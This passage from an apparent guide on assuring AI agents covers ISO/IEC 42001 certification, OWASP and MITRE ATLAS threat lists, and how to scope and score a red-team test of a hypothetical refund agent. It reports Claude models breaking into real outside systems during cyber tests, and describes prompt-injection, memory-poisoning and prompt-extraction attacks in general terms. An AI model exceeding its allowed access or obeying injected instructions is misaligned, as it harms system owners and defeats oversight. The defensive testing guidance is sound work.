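Certifiers earn fees from the companies they judge, so a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for those that certify AI management systems. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) bars them from consulting for their certification clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. They also may not do internal audits for these clients, even under another name such as "inspection", or outsource the certification work.

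The standard also sets a minimum background for auditors. Each needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of AI-related work, which may be part of those four years, and 24 hours of audit training. They also need recent auditing experience of at least ten days or three audits. Audit team leaders need more, but until the end of 2027 three information security audits can replace three AI audits.

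An auditor with only one year's background can check that a vendor ran its attack tests before a release, but may not be able to judge how good they were. The audit team as a whole must be competent in the client's kind of AI, which should help, but the standard leaves the certifier to define how deep that knowledge must be.

ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certifier to ask, before the audit, whether any relevant information will be withheld as confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how well controls work. If the certifier cannot audit the system properly without that information, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access.

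Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. India's accreditor, NABCB, for example, uses its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which reproduces the clauses of ISO/IEC 42006 for the reviewer to go through. Accreditation gives buyers a quick first check on a certificate, since anyone can issue one.

Every certificate must include the version of the Statement of Applicability it is based on and a statement that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. Auditdata's certificate includes both. A vendor that puts an "ISO 42001 certified" badge on the refund agent itself would contradict the wording of its own certificate.

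### Where red-teaming could fit

Red-teaming fits most easily under control A.6.2.4, on verification and validation. Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks it against what its users need. Cyberday, a compliance software vendor, paraphrases the control in *A.6.2.4* as requiring documented procedures and explicit criteria for how and when to apply them. NIST's crosswalk also links this part of the standard to AI testing.

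The control doesn't specify which attacks to test, how many attempts to make or what result counts as a pass. A vendor could satisfy it by running 500 ordinary customer requests before each release and setting a target for correct answers. Another could hire outsiders to spend two weeks trying to steal refunds. Both would have defined and documented their tests, and both could hold the same certificate.

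ISO/IEC explains in the introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 that the standard avoids specific guidance on management processes, and that organisations can combine it with other frameworks and their own experience. *From Cloud Security to AI Assurance* (2025), by the American audit firm and certifier Schellman, describes the standard as a set of high-level requirements and recommends a more detailed catalogue of controls to help companies put those requirements into practice.

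A vendor can still use the standard to commit itself to red-teaming by adding its own control to the Statement of Applicability, such as "outside testers make at least 400 prompt injection attempts before every major release, and no release goes ahead if any attempt produces a payment". The auditor would then have something definite to check, but the vendor would also have a new way to fail the audit. A competitor that promises only "appropriate testing" will find it much easier to show that it kept its word. A buyer should count a specific promise in a vendor's favour, even if the audit report records a lapse.

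*Certified Compliant, Demonstrably Vulnerable* (Singh, 2026) describes a kind of failure that the audit can miss. In its hypothetical scenario, a company buys an AI assistant whose vendor has supplied the necessary compliance certifications, and the company's own test queries reveal no problems. Weeks later, an employee gets the assistant to reveal its entire system prompt in casual conversation. This could happen even if the auditor made no mistakes. Singh holds a lead auditor credential for ISO/IEC 42001.

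### What real certificates cover

CMiC (2026), a Canadian company that makes software for construction firms, announced its certificate on 1 September. The press release's headline refers to its "AI-powered NEXUS Platform", but the stated scope is only "AL, its AI-powered analytics and reporting chatbot within the NEXUS platform". The release also describes AI agents that reconcile accounts, match purchase orders and assign costs, and it does not name any of them as certified.

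The difference matters because a person has a chance to notice when a chatbot misreports a figure, but an agent that matches the wrong purchase order may already have changed the accounts. Schellman carried out the certification. In the release, its managing principal, Danny Manimbo, speaks of the need for rigorous governance as AI enters "mission-critical workflows like cost control and project delivery". According to the release, the agents do much of that work, so a customer who reads it quickly could easily conclude that the certificate covers the agents.

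Auditdata's certificate instead covers the use of AI "to support software development, operation, and continual improvement of products", and its use in consulting and internal processes, but names no AI product. A hospital that bought an AI feature from the company would need to ask whether the management system covers that feature or only the AI tools that Auditdata's staff use.

Cloud providers tend to list named services in the scope of their certificates. Amazon Web Services' (AWS) certificate from November 2024 originally covered Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe, according to Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*. The surveillance audit a year later produced no findings. The refund agent's vendor could build on Bedrock, which gives companies access to language models, but the certificate would not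 cover the agent, its system prompt, its refund tool or its $100 cap. AWS tells customers that they remain responsible for defining their own scope, running their own controls and showing an auditor that they conform.

In its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*, Microsoft likewise names Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat as the services in scope, and tells customers who want certification for their own implementation to hire an assessor. The certificate would not cover, for example, a customer's decision to give every employee access to the payroll folder, which would let Copilot use the files there to answer their questions.

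Copilot also shows that a management system can stay certified while the technology it covers changes. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that Copilot was first certified in March 2025 and that this year's audit recorded no nonconformities and no suggestions for improvement. Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes AI Security Audit Again With Zero Issues* reports that Copilot began using multiple AI models between the two audits. Two models can react quite differently to the same injected instruction. The clean audit is decent evidence that Microsoft has an orderly process for making such a change, but it doesn't show whether Copilot became easier or harder to attack.

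Some announcements don't state the certification's scope. In January 2025, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced that Schellman had certified "our AI management system", without naming a product (Anthropic, 2025). It put the certificate in its online Trust Center, where buyers can look up the details. An Anthropic support page lists the certification among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work, and directs users of its consumer products to a separate page. The credentials on the first page may therefore not apply to a company's staff when they use personal accounts.

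### Does a certificate show compliance with the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act is a binding law, and its heaviest duties fall on providers of "high-risk" AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products that EU law already regulates, or if its purpose appears on a list that includes employment, education, law enforcement and credit scoring. The refund agent is probably not on the list. But suppose the vendor extended it to decide which customers may pay in instalments. That would involve assessing people's creditworthiness, so Articles 9 to 15 would probably apply to the extended agent. The middle column below summarises those duties, and the right-hand column shows what a certified vendor might already have:

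| Article | Duty | Possible head start |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, with testing | A risk assessment, against the vendor's own criteria |
| 10 | Use suitable data, and check it for bias and gaps | Data records, if the vendor did not exclude those controls |
| 11 | Prepare technical documentation before putting the system on the market | Design documents and test reports |
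| 12 | Build in automatic logging | Logs of the agent's tool calls |
| 13 | Give the companies that use the system clear instructions | User documentation |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee and stop it | Named staff with responsibility for it |
| 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including against data poisoning and manipulated inputs | Whatever attack tests the vendor chose to run |

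ISO/IEC 42001 overlaps least with the EU AI Act at Article 15, which concerns how well a system withstands attack, because the certificate shows only that the vendor has a procedure for testing. Dhiman points out that the Act ties its duties to placing a system on the market and using it, however mature the provider's internal management is. A provider that completes the Act's assessment puts a CE mark on the high-risk system, whereas the ISO certificate expressly does not authorise a product label.

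Under Article 40 of the Act, only a harmonised standard gives the systems that meet it a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities treat them as meeting the duties the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. The European Commission asks Europe's standards bodies to turn the law's duties into technical requirements, and then publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. Providers can comply without a harmonised standard, but they then have to show for themselves that their approach satisfies the law.

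CEN, one of the European standards bodies, approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard on 13 March 2026, and national bodies had until September to adopt it. A vendor can now truthfully say that it holds a certificate for a European standard. This could mislead buyers, because adoption by CEN does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. CEN adopted the international text unchanged, and the foreword mentions neither the Act nor a request from the Commission. The European bodies also drafted a separate standard, prEN 18286, for the quality management system that Article 17 requires from providers of high-risk systems, which suggests that ISO/IEC 42001 does not meet that requirement.

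The claim is also premature. The high-risk duties for listed uses, such as credit scoring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Dhiman describes how the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that EU negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the new date is 2 August 2028. The separate duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A vendor that says in December 2026 that its certificate proves compliance with the high-risk rules is therefore claiming to meet duties that do not apply yet, based on a standard that was not written for them.

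Supporters can accept all of this and still think certification worth having. Dhiman argues that a company can use one library of controls and one store of evidence for ISO certification, NIST's framework and the Act, while keeping the legal duties distinct. Otherwise, its security, engineering and legal teams may each keep their own list of AI systems and record of risks. KPMG Canada (2026), which holds a certificate, argues more generally that leaders can make decisions faster and with more assurance when they can see how the organisation uses AI and who is accountable for it.

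The size of any saving is unknown, because KPMG holds the certificate and is describing its own success, and Dhiman acknowledges that his model has not been tested in long-term field studies. The argument is still persuasive for the parts of the Act that depend on how a vendor is organised. A vendor that has never listed its AI systems or recorded who approves a release will struggle to assemble technical documentation in the last month before the deadline, and preparing for certification forces it to start earlier.

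How much the work helps depends on choices the vendor makes well before the audit. If it leaves the instalment decision out of scope, it could reach December 2027 with a valid certificate but almost no evidence covering the one system the Act treats as high-risk. It would do better to include that system now, assess the harm to people wrongly refused credit, and add the attack tests it will need for Article 15 to its Statement of Applicability.

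## Threat lists and red-team scope: OWASP and MITRE ATLAS

A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 has to define how it tests its AI systems, but it chooses the attacks itself. It usually starts from a published threat list. OWASP maintains two well-known ones, one for applications built on large language models (LLMs) and one for agents. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains a much longer catalogue of attacks called ATLAS.

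These lists give testers ideas and a shared set of names for what they find. None of them sets a number of attempts or a pass mark, so a vendor also needs a written scope for each test.

### The 2026 Top 10 for language model applications

OWASP first published its Top 10 for LLM Applications in 2023, and OWASP (2026) released the current edition on 3 August. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that this edition kept all ten categories from 2025, moved eight of them and renamed one. The new order, as listed in SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, is below, with examples for the refund agent:

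| 2026 code | Risk | Place in 2025 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt injection | 1 | A pasted "supervisor's message" leads the agent to request a refund |
| LLM02 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | The agent gives one customer another's address |
| LLM03 | Excessive agency | 6 | The refund tool works on any order, not just the customer's own |
| LLM04 | Supply chain | 3 | An attacker has altered a software library the agent uses |
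| LLM05 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone tampered with the model's training data |
| LLM06 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | A script keeps the agent talking and runs up the bill |
| LLM07 | Misinformation | 9 | The agent invents a 90-day returns policy |
| LLM08 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as "system prompt leakage" | A customer gets the agent to repeat its private instructions |
| LLM09 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Someone plants a false policy in the database the agent searches |
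| LLM10 | Improper output handling | 5 | The shop's website runs code that the agent put in a reply |

Excessive agency means giving a system more power than its job needs. It climbed to third as developers gave models more tools. SecureFlag describes a case much like the refund agent. A support agent only needs to read order histories, but its tool can also issue refunds without approval. An attacker sends a message that gets the agent to issue one, and doesn't have to break into anything because the agent already has permission.

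OWASP still ranks the risks mainly by a vote of its community, but for the 2026 list it also analysed incidents. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports 7,714 incidents, all from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to use. The two methods gave different results in places. A headline in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) says that the top risk "almost didn't make it".

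Voters may favour risks they have read about. Vulnerability databases collect flaws that people report in software products, and a shop that loses $90 to a persuasive customer has little reason to file an entry. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to how a particular vendor should divide its testing time. For example, improper output handling ranks last, but it could be the worst problem for an application that runs whatever code the model writes.

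Citadelo also reports that OWASP now considers prompt injection impossible to prevent and tells designers to assume that an attacker will fool the model. Respan explains that a language model receives its instructions, the customer's message and any retrieved documents as one stream, with no enforced boundary between them. A database separates commands from data, so programmers can stop a customer's name from running as a command. A vendor that writes "prompt injection: eliminated" in its table is claiming to do something OWASP considers impossible. The table would be more useful if it described what the payment software does after an attacker has fooled the model.

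### Ten risks for agents

In December 2025 OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed, and the reviewers included people from NIST and the European Commission. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, link six of the ten risks to a named incident:

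| Code | Risk | What goes wrong | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions change what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with permissions beyond its job | None named |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A component that the agent loads while running is malicious | GitHub MCP exploit |
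| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a command that lets an attacker take over a computer | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | Planted information distorts the agent's later decisions | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | An agent accepts a forged message from another agent | None named |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | None named |
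| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A polished explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful | None named |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | The agent departs from its task and may conceal this | Replit |

ASI01, ASI02 and ASI03 matter most for the refund agent. ASI09 applies to refunds above $100, because an employee has to approve them and the agent's summary of the case could persuade that employee. ASI07 hardly applies, since the agent works alone. The vendor should mark that row "not applicable" and give the reason, as it would in an ISO Statement of Applicability.

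The boundaries between categories are loose. Auth0 defines rogue agents as compromised ones, which suggests an attacker, but Sotiropoulos and colleagues write of misalignment and self-directed action, which need no attacker. If the refund agent started approving every complaint because that ended conversations faster, one vendor might file the problem under ASI10 and another might call it an ordinary bug.

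### Tactics and techniques in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. In both, a tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at a given stage, and a technique is a way of achieving it. For example, MITRE defines the Execution tactic as trying to run malicious code embedded in AI artifacts or software. ATLAS also contains mitigations and case studies.

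A tester can describe an attack on the refund agent as a sequence of ATLAS entries. Suppose the agent can now read incoming email, and an attacker sends the shop a message with hidden instructions. This is indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001), which MITRE defines as prompt injection through a separate data source, such as a database or website. The agent then calls its refund tool, which is AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053). The lost money falls under the Impact tactic.

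Splitting the attack into steps helps the vendor see where to interrupt it. The vendor could filter the email or restrict the refund tool. Restricting the tool also stops attacks that arrive by another route.

MITRE's *Updates* (2025) added a label for the evidence behind each technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. A vendor with two weeks for testing could reasonably begin with the realized techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that sorts the catalogue by this label, as well as early playbooks for imitating attacks, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots.

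ATLAS grows quickly, and since 2026 MITRE has updated it monthly. It had 66 techniques in September 2025, and MITRE (2026) listed 101 in May. A vendor that tested the same 60 techniques would cover 91% of the first version but 59% of the second, so any ATLAS coverage percentage in a vendor's table needs the version beside it.

### From a threat to a requirement

Akto, a security vendor, calls ATLAS "the threat vocabulary, not the control layer". The same applies to OWASP's lists. To use OWASP's "excessive agency" entry in a mapping, a vendor first has to turn it into a requirement, for example that an agent can refund only the orders of the customer it is talking to.

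OWASP's Top 10 entries suggest mitigations, so a vendor can cite one as the source of a control. But "OWASP Top 10 compliant" has no clear meaning, because a company could claim it after adopting one suggestion per category or all of them. Respan contrasts the Top 10 with OWASP's verification standard, which lists controls to check. OWASP has also published mappings from its lists to other frameworks, including AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents.

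The threat model for the agent software OpenClaw is a good example of how to use a threat list. Each entry gives the ATLAS technique, the route of attack, the affected components, the current mitigations, the residual risk and recommendations. Readers can dispute the assessment of residual risk, which is impossible when a table contains only the technique's number and a tick.

### Four layers to test

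OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides the system under test into four layers and gives each one a checklist. Together the checklists contain more than 200 tasks. For the refund agent, the layers would be:

- **Model.** The language model on its own. Testers look for bias and harmful content, try to extract training data, and see how easily the model drops its instructions.
- **Implementation.** The system prompt, the filters, the documents the agent searches and the limits on its tools. Testers might plant a false returns policy among the help pages.
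- **System.** The servers, software libraries and connections around the model. One task is to look for "denial of wallet", where an attacker makes the system spend so much on computing that the owner suffers.
- **Runtime.** The people and business processes that depend on the agent. Testers could send staff a series of plausible but false claims above $100 and count how many they approve.

The last layer is easy to leave out because no software fails in it. An employee who approves 150 refunds a day and has seen only good recommendations for months may be approving them without checking. A vendor cannot test this alone, since the employees work for the shop.

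Automated tools don't cover the layers evenly. OWASP notes that they typically suit standalone models or web interfaces, and that people still have to check whether a tool has labelled the results correctly. Testers can reuse results from model tests, for instance by trying the prompts that fooled the model against the complete agent. Some tests don't need a model. For example, testers can check whether a filter blocks card numbers by typing one in, which is quicker than getting a model to produce one.

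A team is unlikely to do all 200 tasks for a $100 refund tool. OWASP recommends choosing tasks by business risk, giving priority to systems that face customers, hold sensitive data or trigger actions. The refund agent does all three, so it deserves more testing than a program that sorts support tickets.

### Eight phases of an engagement

OWASP followed the guide with a GenAI Red Teaming Manual, which was open for public comment in July 2026. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* describes it as an eight-phase methodology. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, explains the phases, which the refund agent's testers could follow like this:

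1. **Planning and scoping.** The shop, vendor and testers agree on objectives and rules.
2. **Reconnaissance and fingerprinting.** Testers learn what they can about the agent from outside, such as which family of models it uses.
3. **Surface mapping.** They chart every way in, including chat, email and the help pages, and match known threats to each.
4. **Exploitation.** They attack.
5. **Persistence and escalation.** They check whether a success outlasts the conversation, for instance through a false note in the agent's memory, and whether it opens up restricted actions.
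6. **Post-exploitation and impact.** They work out how much money or data an attacker could have taken.
7. **Evaluation and reporting.** They calculate success rates and write up the findings for executives, engineers and compliance staff.
8. **Post-engagement and remediation.** The vendor fixes the flaws, adds the successful attacks to its automatic tests for later releases and sets up monitoring to detect them.

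The eighth phase is the most useful to a customer who buys the product a year later. A report from October becomes more out of date with every release, but attacks that the vendor repeats automatically before each release keep producing new evidence. These tests only cover known attacks, and a determined attacker will vary them.

### A scope statement for the refund agent

OWASP recommends that a scope define exactly which systems the testers will attack, what kinds of tests they will run and what is off limits, with explicit success criteria. The guide does not supply a finished statement for an agent that handles money. One for the refund agent might look like this:

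| Item | Agreed text |
|---|---|
| System | Release 3.3, with the model version, system prompt and filters that customers will get. No changes during the test |
| Tools | Order lookup, refunds and incoming email |
| Environment | A copy of the shop with invented customers and orders, connected to the payment provider's test service. An engineer from outside the team confirms before each session that it cannot reach live systems |
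| Attacker's access | An ordinary customer account and an email address. No source code or staff login |
| Harms | A refund above $100 without approval, a second refund on one order, or a refund on another customer's order |
| Excluded actions | Attacks on the payment provider or the model's developer, flooding the service, and contact with real customers or staff |
| Attempts | 200, made up of 40 attack scripts run five times each, always in a new conversation. Half use chat and half use email |
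| Success criterion | The payment log shows that the software accepted a refund in one of the three forbidden categories. Blocked requests go in a separate count |
| Stop conditions | Any contact with a live system, any real customer's data or any real payment. The test lead stops the session and calls the shop at once |

The line on the attacker's access limits what the result can show. A test from an ordinary account reveals little about what a dishonest employee could do. OWASP suggests that systems deeply connected to business processes may need a test that gives the attackers inside information or assumes they have already broken in. The shop might commission such a test separately.

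Setting the number of attempts in advance also matters. Otherwise, the vendor might end the test as soon as the results looked good, or the testers might continue until an attack worked and report only that success.

The success criterion uses the payment log because the agent's words are unreliable evidence of what it did. The testing tool Promptfoo lets users supply examples for the grader that marks each reply. In one of Promptfoo's examples, the reply "I've booked your flight to Paris" fails because it "books a flight". Grading the reply alone works for a chatbot that must never promise a booking, but the refund agent could announce a refund that the payment software had blocked, or issue one without mentioning it. A grader that read only the replies would get both cases wrong.

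### Why the environment belongs in the scope

Cybersecurity tests in 2026 showed what can happen when the environment line is wrong. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during such tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models' behaviour was misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

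The incidents involved both a setup error and bad judgement by the models. A scope statement can't do much about the judgement, but it can require someone to check the setup. Telling a model that it is in a simulation doesn't contain it, and in these cases the claim was false. The owners of the outside systems had not agreed to any test.

The comparable mistake with the refund agent would be to leave a live payment key or a real mailing list in the test copy. Successful attacks would then move real money, and the email tool could send messages to real customers. The sample statement therefore assigns the check to an engineer outside the team and requires it before each session, because a setting can change overnight.

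If the testers added "this is only a test" to the system prompt, the agent might behave differently than it does in the shop, and the results might not apply there. The sample scope therefore keeps the production prompt and relies on the network and the payment provider's test service for safety.

### What six successes in 200 attempts show

Suppose the payment software accepted six forbidden refunds during the test, all on orders that belonged to other customers. Neither limit stopped them because each refund was for less than $100 and was the first on its order. The attack success rate is 6 divided by 200, or 3%.

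With so few successes, chance has a large effect on that figure. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. Here it runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%, using the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions. A competitor with four successes in 200 has therefore not shown that its agent is safer.

A low rate may also be little comfort when attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance, an attacker who makes 20 has a 46% chance of at least one refund:

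1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46

NeuralTrust lists pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attack attempts succeeds, among the metrics in OWASP's manual. For a shop that lets anyone open a new chat, pass@20 is more informative than the success rate for a single attempt.

Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but the testers ran each of 40 scripts five times. Suppose one script succeeded all five times and another succeeded once. The average is still 3%, but an attacker who finds the first script can probably get a refund whenever they like. The interval also understates the uncertainty, because the testers tried only 40 different ideas. A report should give the results for each script as well as the total.

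Five repeats may be too few to find an unreliable attack. OWASP gives the example of flagging a prompt that works after 15 attempts. If a script works 3% of the time, 15 attempts will miss it about 63% of the time. More repeats would help, but so would more scripts, and a vendor with a fixed budget can add one only by cutting the other. For an agent that attackers can reach anonymously, it usually makes sense to try many scripts first and then repeat the promising ones.

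After the six refunds, the vendor adds a rule to the payment software requiring that the order belong to the customer, then reruns all 200 attempts. None succeeds. The true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, and that limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. The rule is better evidence than the rerun because an engineer can read it and confirm that it blocks every refund on someone else's order.

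### "Tested against all ten categories"

Testing tools usually attach a category code to each attack, which makes it easy to produce a report organised by framework. The single finding above could appear in a vendor's mapping five times:

| Framework | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 | LLM01 and LLM03 |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | ASI01 and ASI03 |
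| MITRE ATLAS, with the version | AML.T0051.001 and AML.T0053 |
| NIST AI 600-1 | MS-2.7-007 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A.6.2.4, as a record of verification and validation |

All of these are reasonable, but they come from one test. A customer who sees five completed rows should check whether they all cite the same report. The links are also partly a matter of choice. OWASP places red-teaming under NIST's Map 5.1, which covers the likelihood and size of harms, but the action that names prompt injection is in Measure 2.7. Either entry can be right if the vendor attaches the scope, the results for each script and the retest.

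Category codes can go out of date as well. LLM06 meant sensitive information disclosure in OWASP's 2023 list, excessive agency in 2025 and unbounded consumption in 2026. In *Red Team Frameworks and Plugins*, a table that links the categories to automated tests, LLM06 still has its 2023 meaning and LLM10 is "Model Bias", which isn't a category in the 2025 or 2026 edition. A vendor that copied such a table into a 2026 report would mislead customers about what it had tested. Including the year in the code, as in "LLM06:2026", avoids the problem.

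Even with correct codes, "tested against all ten categories" is a weak statement. If 200 attempts are spread evenly, each category gets 20. If none of the 20 attempts in a category succeeds, the underlying success rate could still be nearly 14%. And if all six successes came from one category, the success rate there would be 30%, even though the overall rate is 3%.

The claim also doesn't account for severity. One successful attack might make the agent write a rude poem, while another might empty the refund account. A tool that counts each as one failure will score a product with one disastrous flaw above a product with five trivial ones.

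MITRE has studied the same problem in conventional security, where teams colour in a chart of ATT&CK techniques to show which attacks they can detect. Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, asks whether a detection rule tagged with a technique detects it reliably, and whether it catches every meaningful way of carrying it out. MITRE's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* examined 144 detection rules and concluded that the tags alone do not show how deep or good the coverage is. The study covered Windows security logs, but the conclusion should apply at least as strongly to prompt injection, since an attacker can phrase the same request in endless ways.

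### Lessons from practice, and the charge of theatre

Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) is one of the fullest accounts a company has published of its own red-teaming. It describes how the work grew as models gained abilities and agents gained access to tools, until the team could no longer test everything by hand. The team uses automation to test more but still considers human judgement essential, for example when deciding whether a chatbot has responded well to someone in distress.

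Two of Microsoft's lessons apply directly to vendors' evidence. The first is that red-teaming differs from safety benchmarking because testers look for harms that no benchmark covers yet. The second is that attackers often don't need sophisticated methods. In one case, a video-processing product was vulnerable because it used an outdated component with an ordinary web security flaw. Testing the model alone would have missed the flaw, which supports OWASP's decision to include the surrounding system.

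Microsoft was describing its own programme, so its account is better evidence of what testers encounter than of how well they protect users. The paper also has far too few cases to show which methods find the most flaws.

A year earlier, Michael Feffer (not the MITRE author) and colleagues had published the best-known criticism of the practice, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). They surveyed research papers and public cases and found that red-teaming exercises differed in their purpose, which was often vague, and in what they tested, who took part and what decisions followed. They argued that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk "verges on security theater", meaning a show of safety without real protection, though they accepted that companies might be using it effectively in private. They also offered a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an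 exercise.

That criticism described the field before OWASP's guide and manual existed. The manual addresses some of it, because a vendor that follows it will have recorded its purpose, target and scoring method. Majumdar and colleagues, who criticised the focus on individual models, proposed in 2025 that organisations red-team the whole process of developing and using a system as well as the model. OWASP's runtime layer partly covers this.

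The criticism of how companies use the results is still valid. OWASP can publish a good method, but the vendor decides whether to fix what the testers find and how much to tell customers. If the shop receives the scope statement, the six failures and the retest, it is much harder to dismiss the testing as theatre.

### Choosing the testers

OWASP has published criteria for evaluating AI red-teaming companies and tools, which a shop or vendor can use before hiring outside testers. *OWASP GenAI Security*, an unofficial guide to the project's publications, summarises the criteria as rigorous methodology, depth of coverage and transparent reporting.

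For the refund agent, a buyer could test the methodology by asking what the testers do when their first attacks fail. A good team adapts its attacks to the agent's answers rather than working through a fixed list of prompts. On coverage, the buyer should ask whether the testers can see the calls to the refund tool or only the chat. On reporting, the buyer should ask for a sample report that lists every attempt, including failed ones.

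The criteria come from a project with commercial participants. NeuralTrust, for example, sells AI security and says the manual's appendix features one of its attack techniques. Commercial involvement doesn't make the advice wrong, and professional testers know a lot about testing. But a company's contribution to an OWASP document doesn't prove to a buyer that its service is good.

### Who has to test, and when

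OWASP's documents are advisory, whereas EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. The standard grew out of a British code of practice from January 2025. It assigns duties to particular parties, including the "developer", who creates or adapts a model or system, and the "system operator", who deploys it.

Developers must test every model, application and system as part of a security assessment before releasing it. System operators must also test before deployment, with the developers' support. For the refund agent, the model's developer and the vendor both count as developers and the shop is the operator, so all three must test. The shop cannot file the vendor's report in place of its own tests, although a small retailer will probably depend heavily on the vendor's help.

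In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Using independent security testers and sharing developers' findings with operators are both marked "should", so a vendor could meet the mandatory parts by testing its own agent and telling the shop very little. The shop would do well to put both recommendations into its contract.

The standard also requires developers to treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. Adding email to the refund agent would surely count as a major update. A shop raising its own refund cap may not count, because the vendor has released no update, so the contract should require a retest then too.

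## Security control catalogues extended to AI: the Cloud Security Alliance matrix

The AI Controls Matrix, published by the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), is a free spreadsheet of security measures for AI systems that run in the cloud. ETSI's standard gives developers and operators separate testing duties, while CSA's matrix divides a much longer list of duties among five kinds of organisation. CSA extended its older Cloud Controls Matrix to make it, so a company that already follows the older catalogue can keep that work and add the AI controls.

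### 247 controls and 320 questions

*AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes the current version of the matrix, which has 247 control objectives in 18 domains. CSA calls each entry a control, but many entries state only a goal and leave the company to choose the measure. For example, AIS-11, in the application and interface security domain, reads in full, "Establish security boundaries for agents."

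The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) lists five attributes for each control: its type, the organisations it applies to, the parts of the technology it concerns, the relevant stages of a language model's life, and the threats it addresses. The refund agent's vendor could filter the spreadsheet by owner and threat instead of reading all 247 rows.

Version 1.0, from July 2025, had 243 control objectives. Version 1.1 has 247, and CSA also aligned its wording with the latest cloud matrix and added a comparison with AIUC-1. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* also lists a new Model Security domain among the changes, but Bregkou dates that domain to version 1.0. A vendor that worked through version 1.0 has therefore already addressed that domain.

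The Model Security domain contains 13 controls, on subjects such as protecting a model's weights. A vendor could fail all 13 and still truthfully report that it meets 95% of the matrix, so a buyer should ask for results by domain.

The matrix comes with a questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ, which now has 320 questions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) gives "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" as an example question. The questionnaire also has a section where the responding company justifies its answers and provides evidence.

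### Five roles

CSA assigns controls to five roles. The right-hand column applies them to the refund agent:

| Role | What it does | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Develops, trains and distributes models | The company that licenses the language model |
| Orchestrated service provider | Runs a platform that connects and manages models | The platform through which the vendor reaches the model, if it uses one |
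| Application provider | Builds products for end users | The vendor |
| Cloud service provider | Supplies the computing infrastructure | The company whose servers host the agent |
| AI customer | Uses AI services or applications | The shop |

One company can have several roles. Amazon would be both the cloud provider and the orchestrated service provider for a vendor that used Bedrock on Amazon's servers. If the vendor fine-tuned the model on old customer conversations, it would probably also take on some of a model provider's duties.

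Some safeguards need two owners. The vendor builds the refund cap, but the shop can raise it. If the vendor's table lists only the vendor as owner, nobody has clearly agreed to reassess the risk when the shop raises the cap from $100 to $500.

### The same control for a vendor and a model developer

CSA publishes separate implementation and auditing guidelines for each role. AIS-11 is probably the most relevant control for the refund agent, but its wording is so brief that nearly all the substance is in these guidelines.

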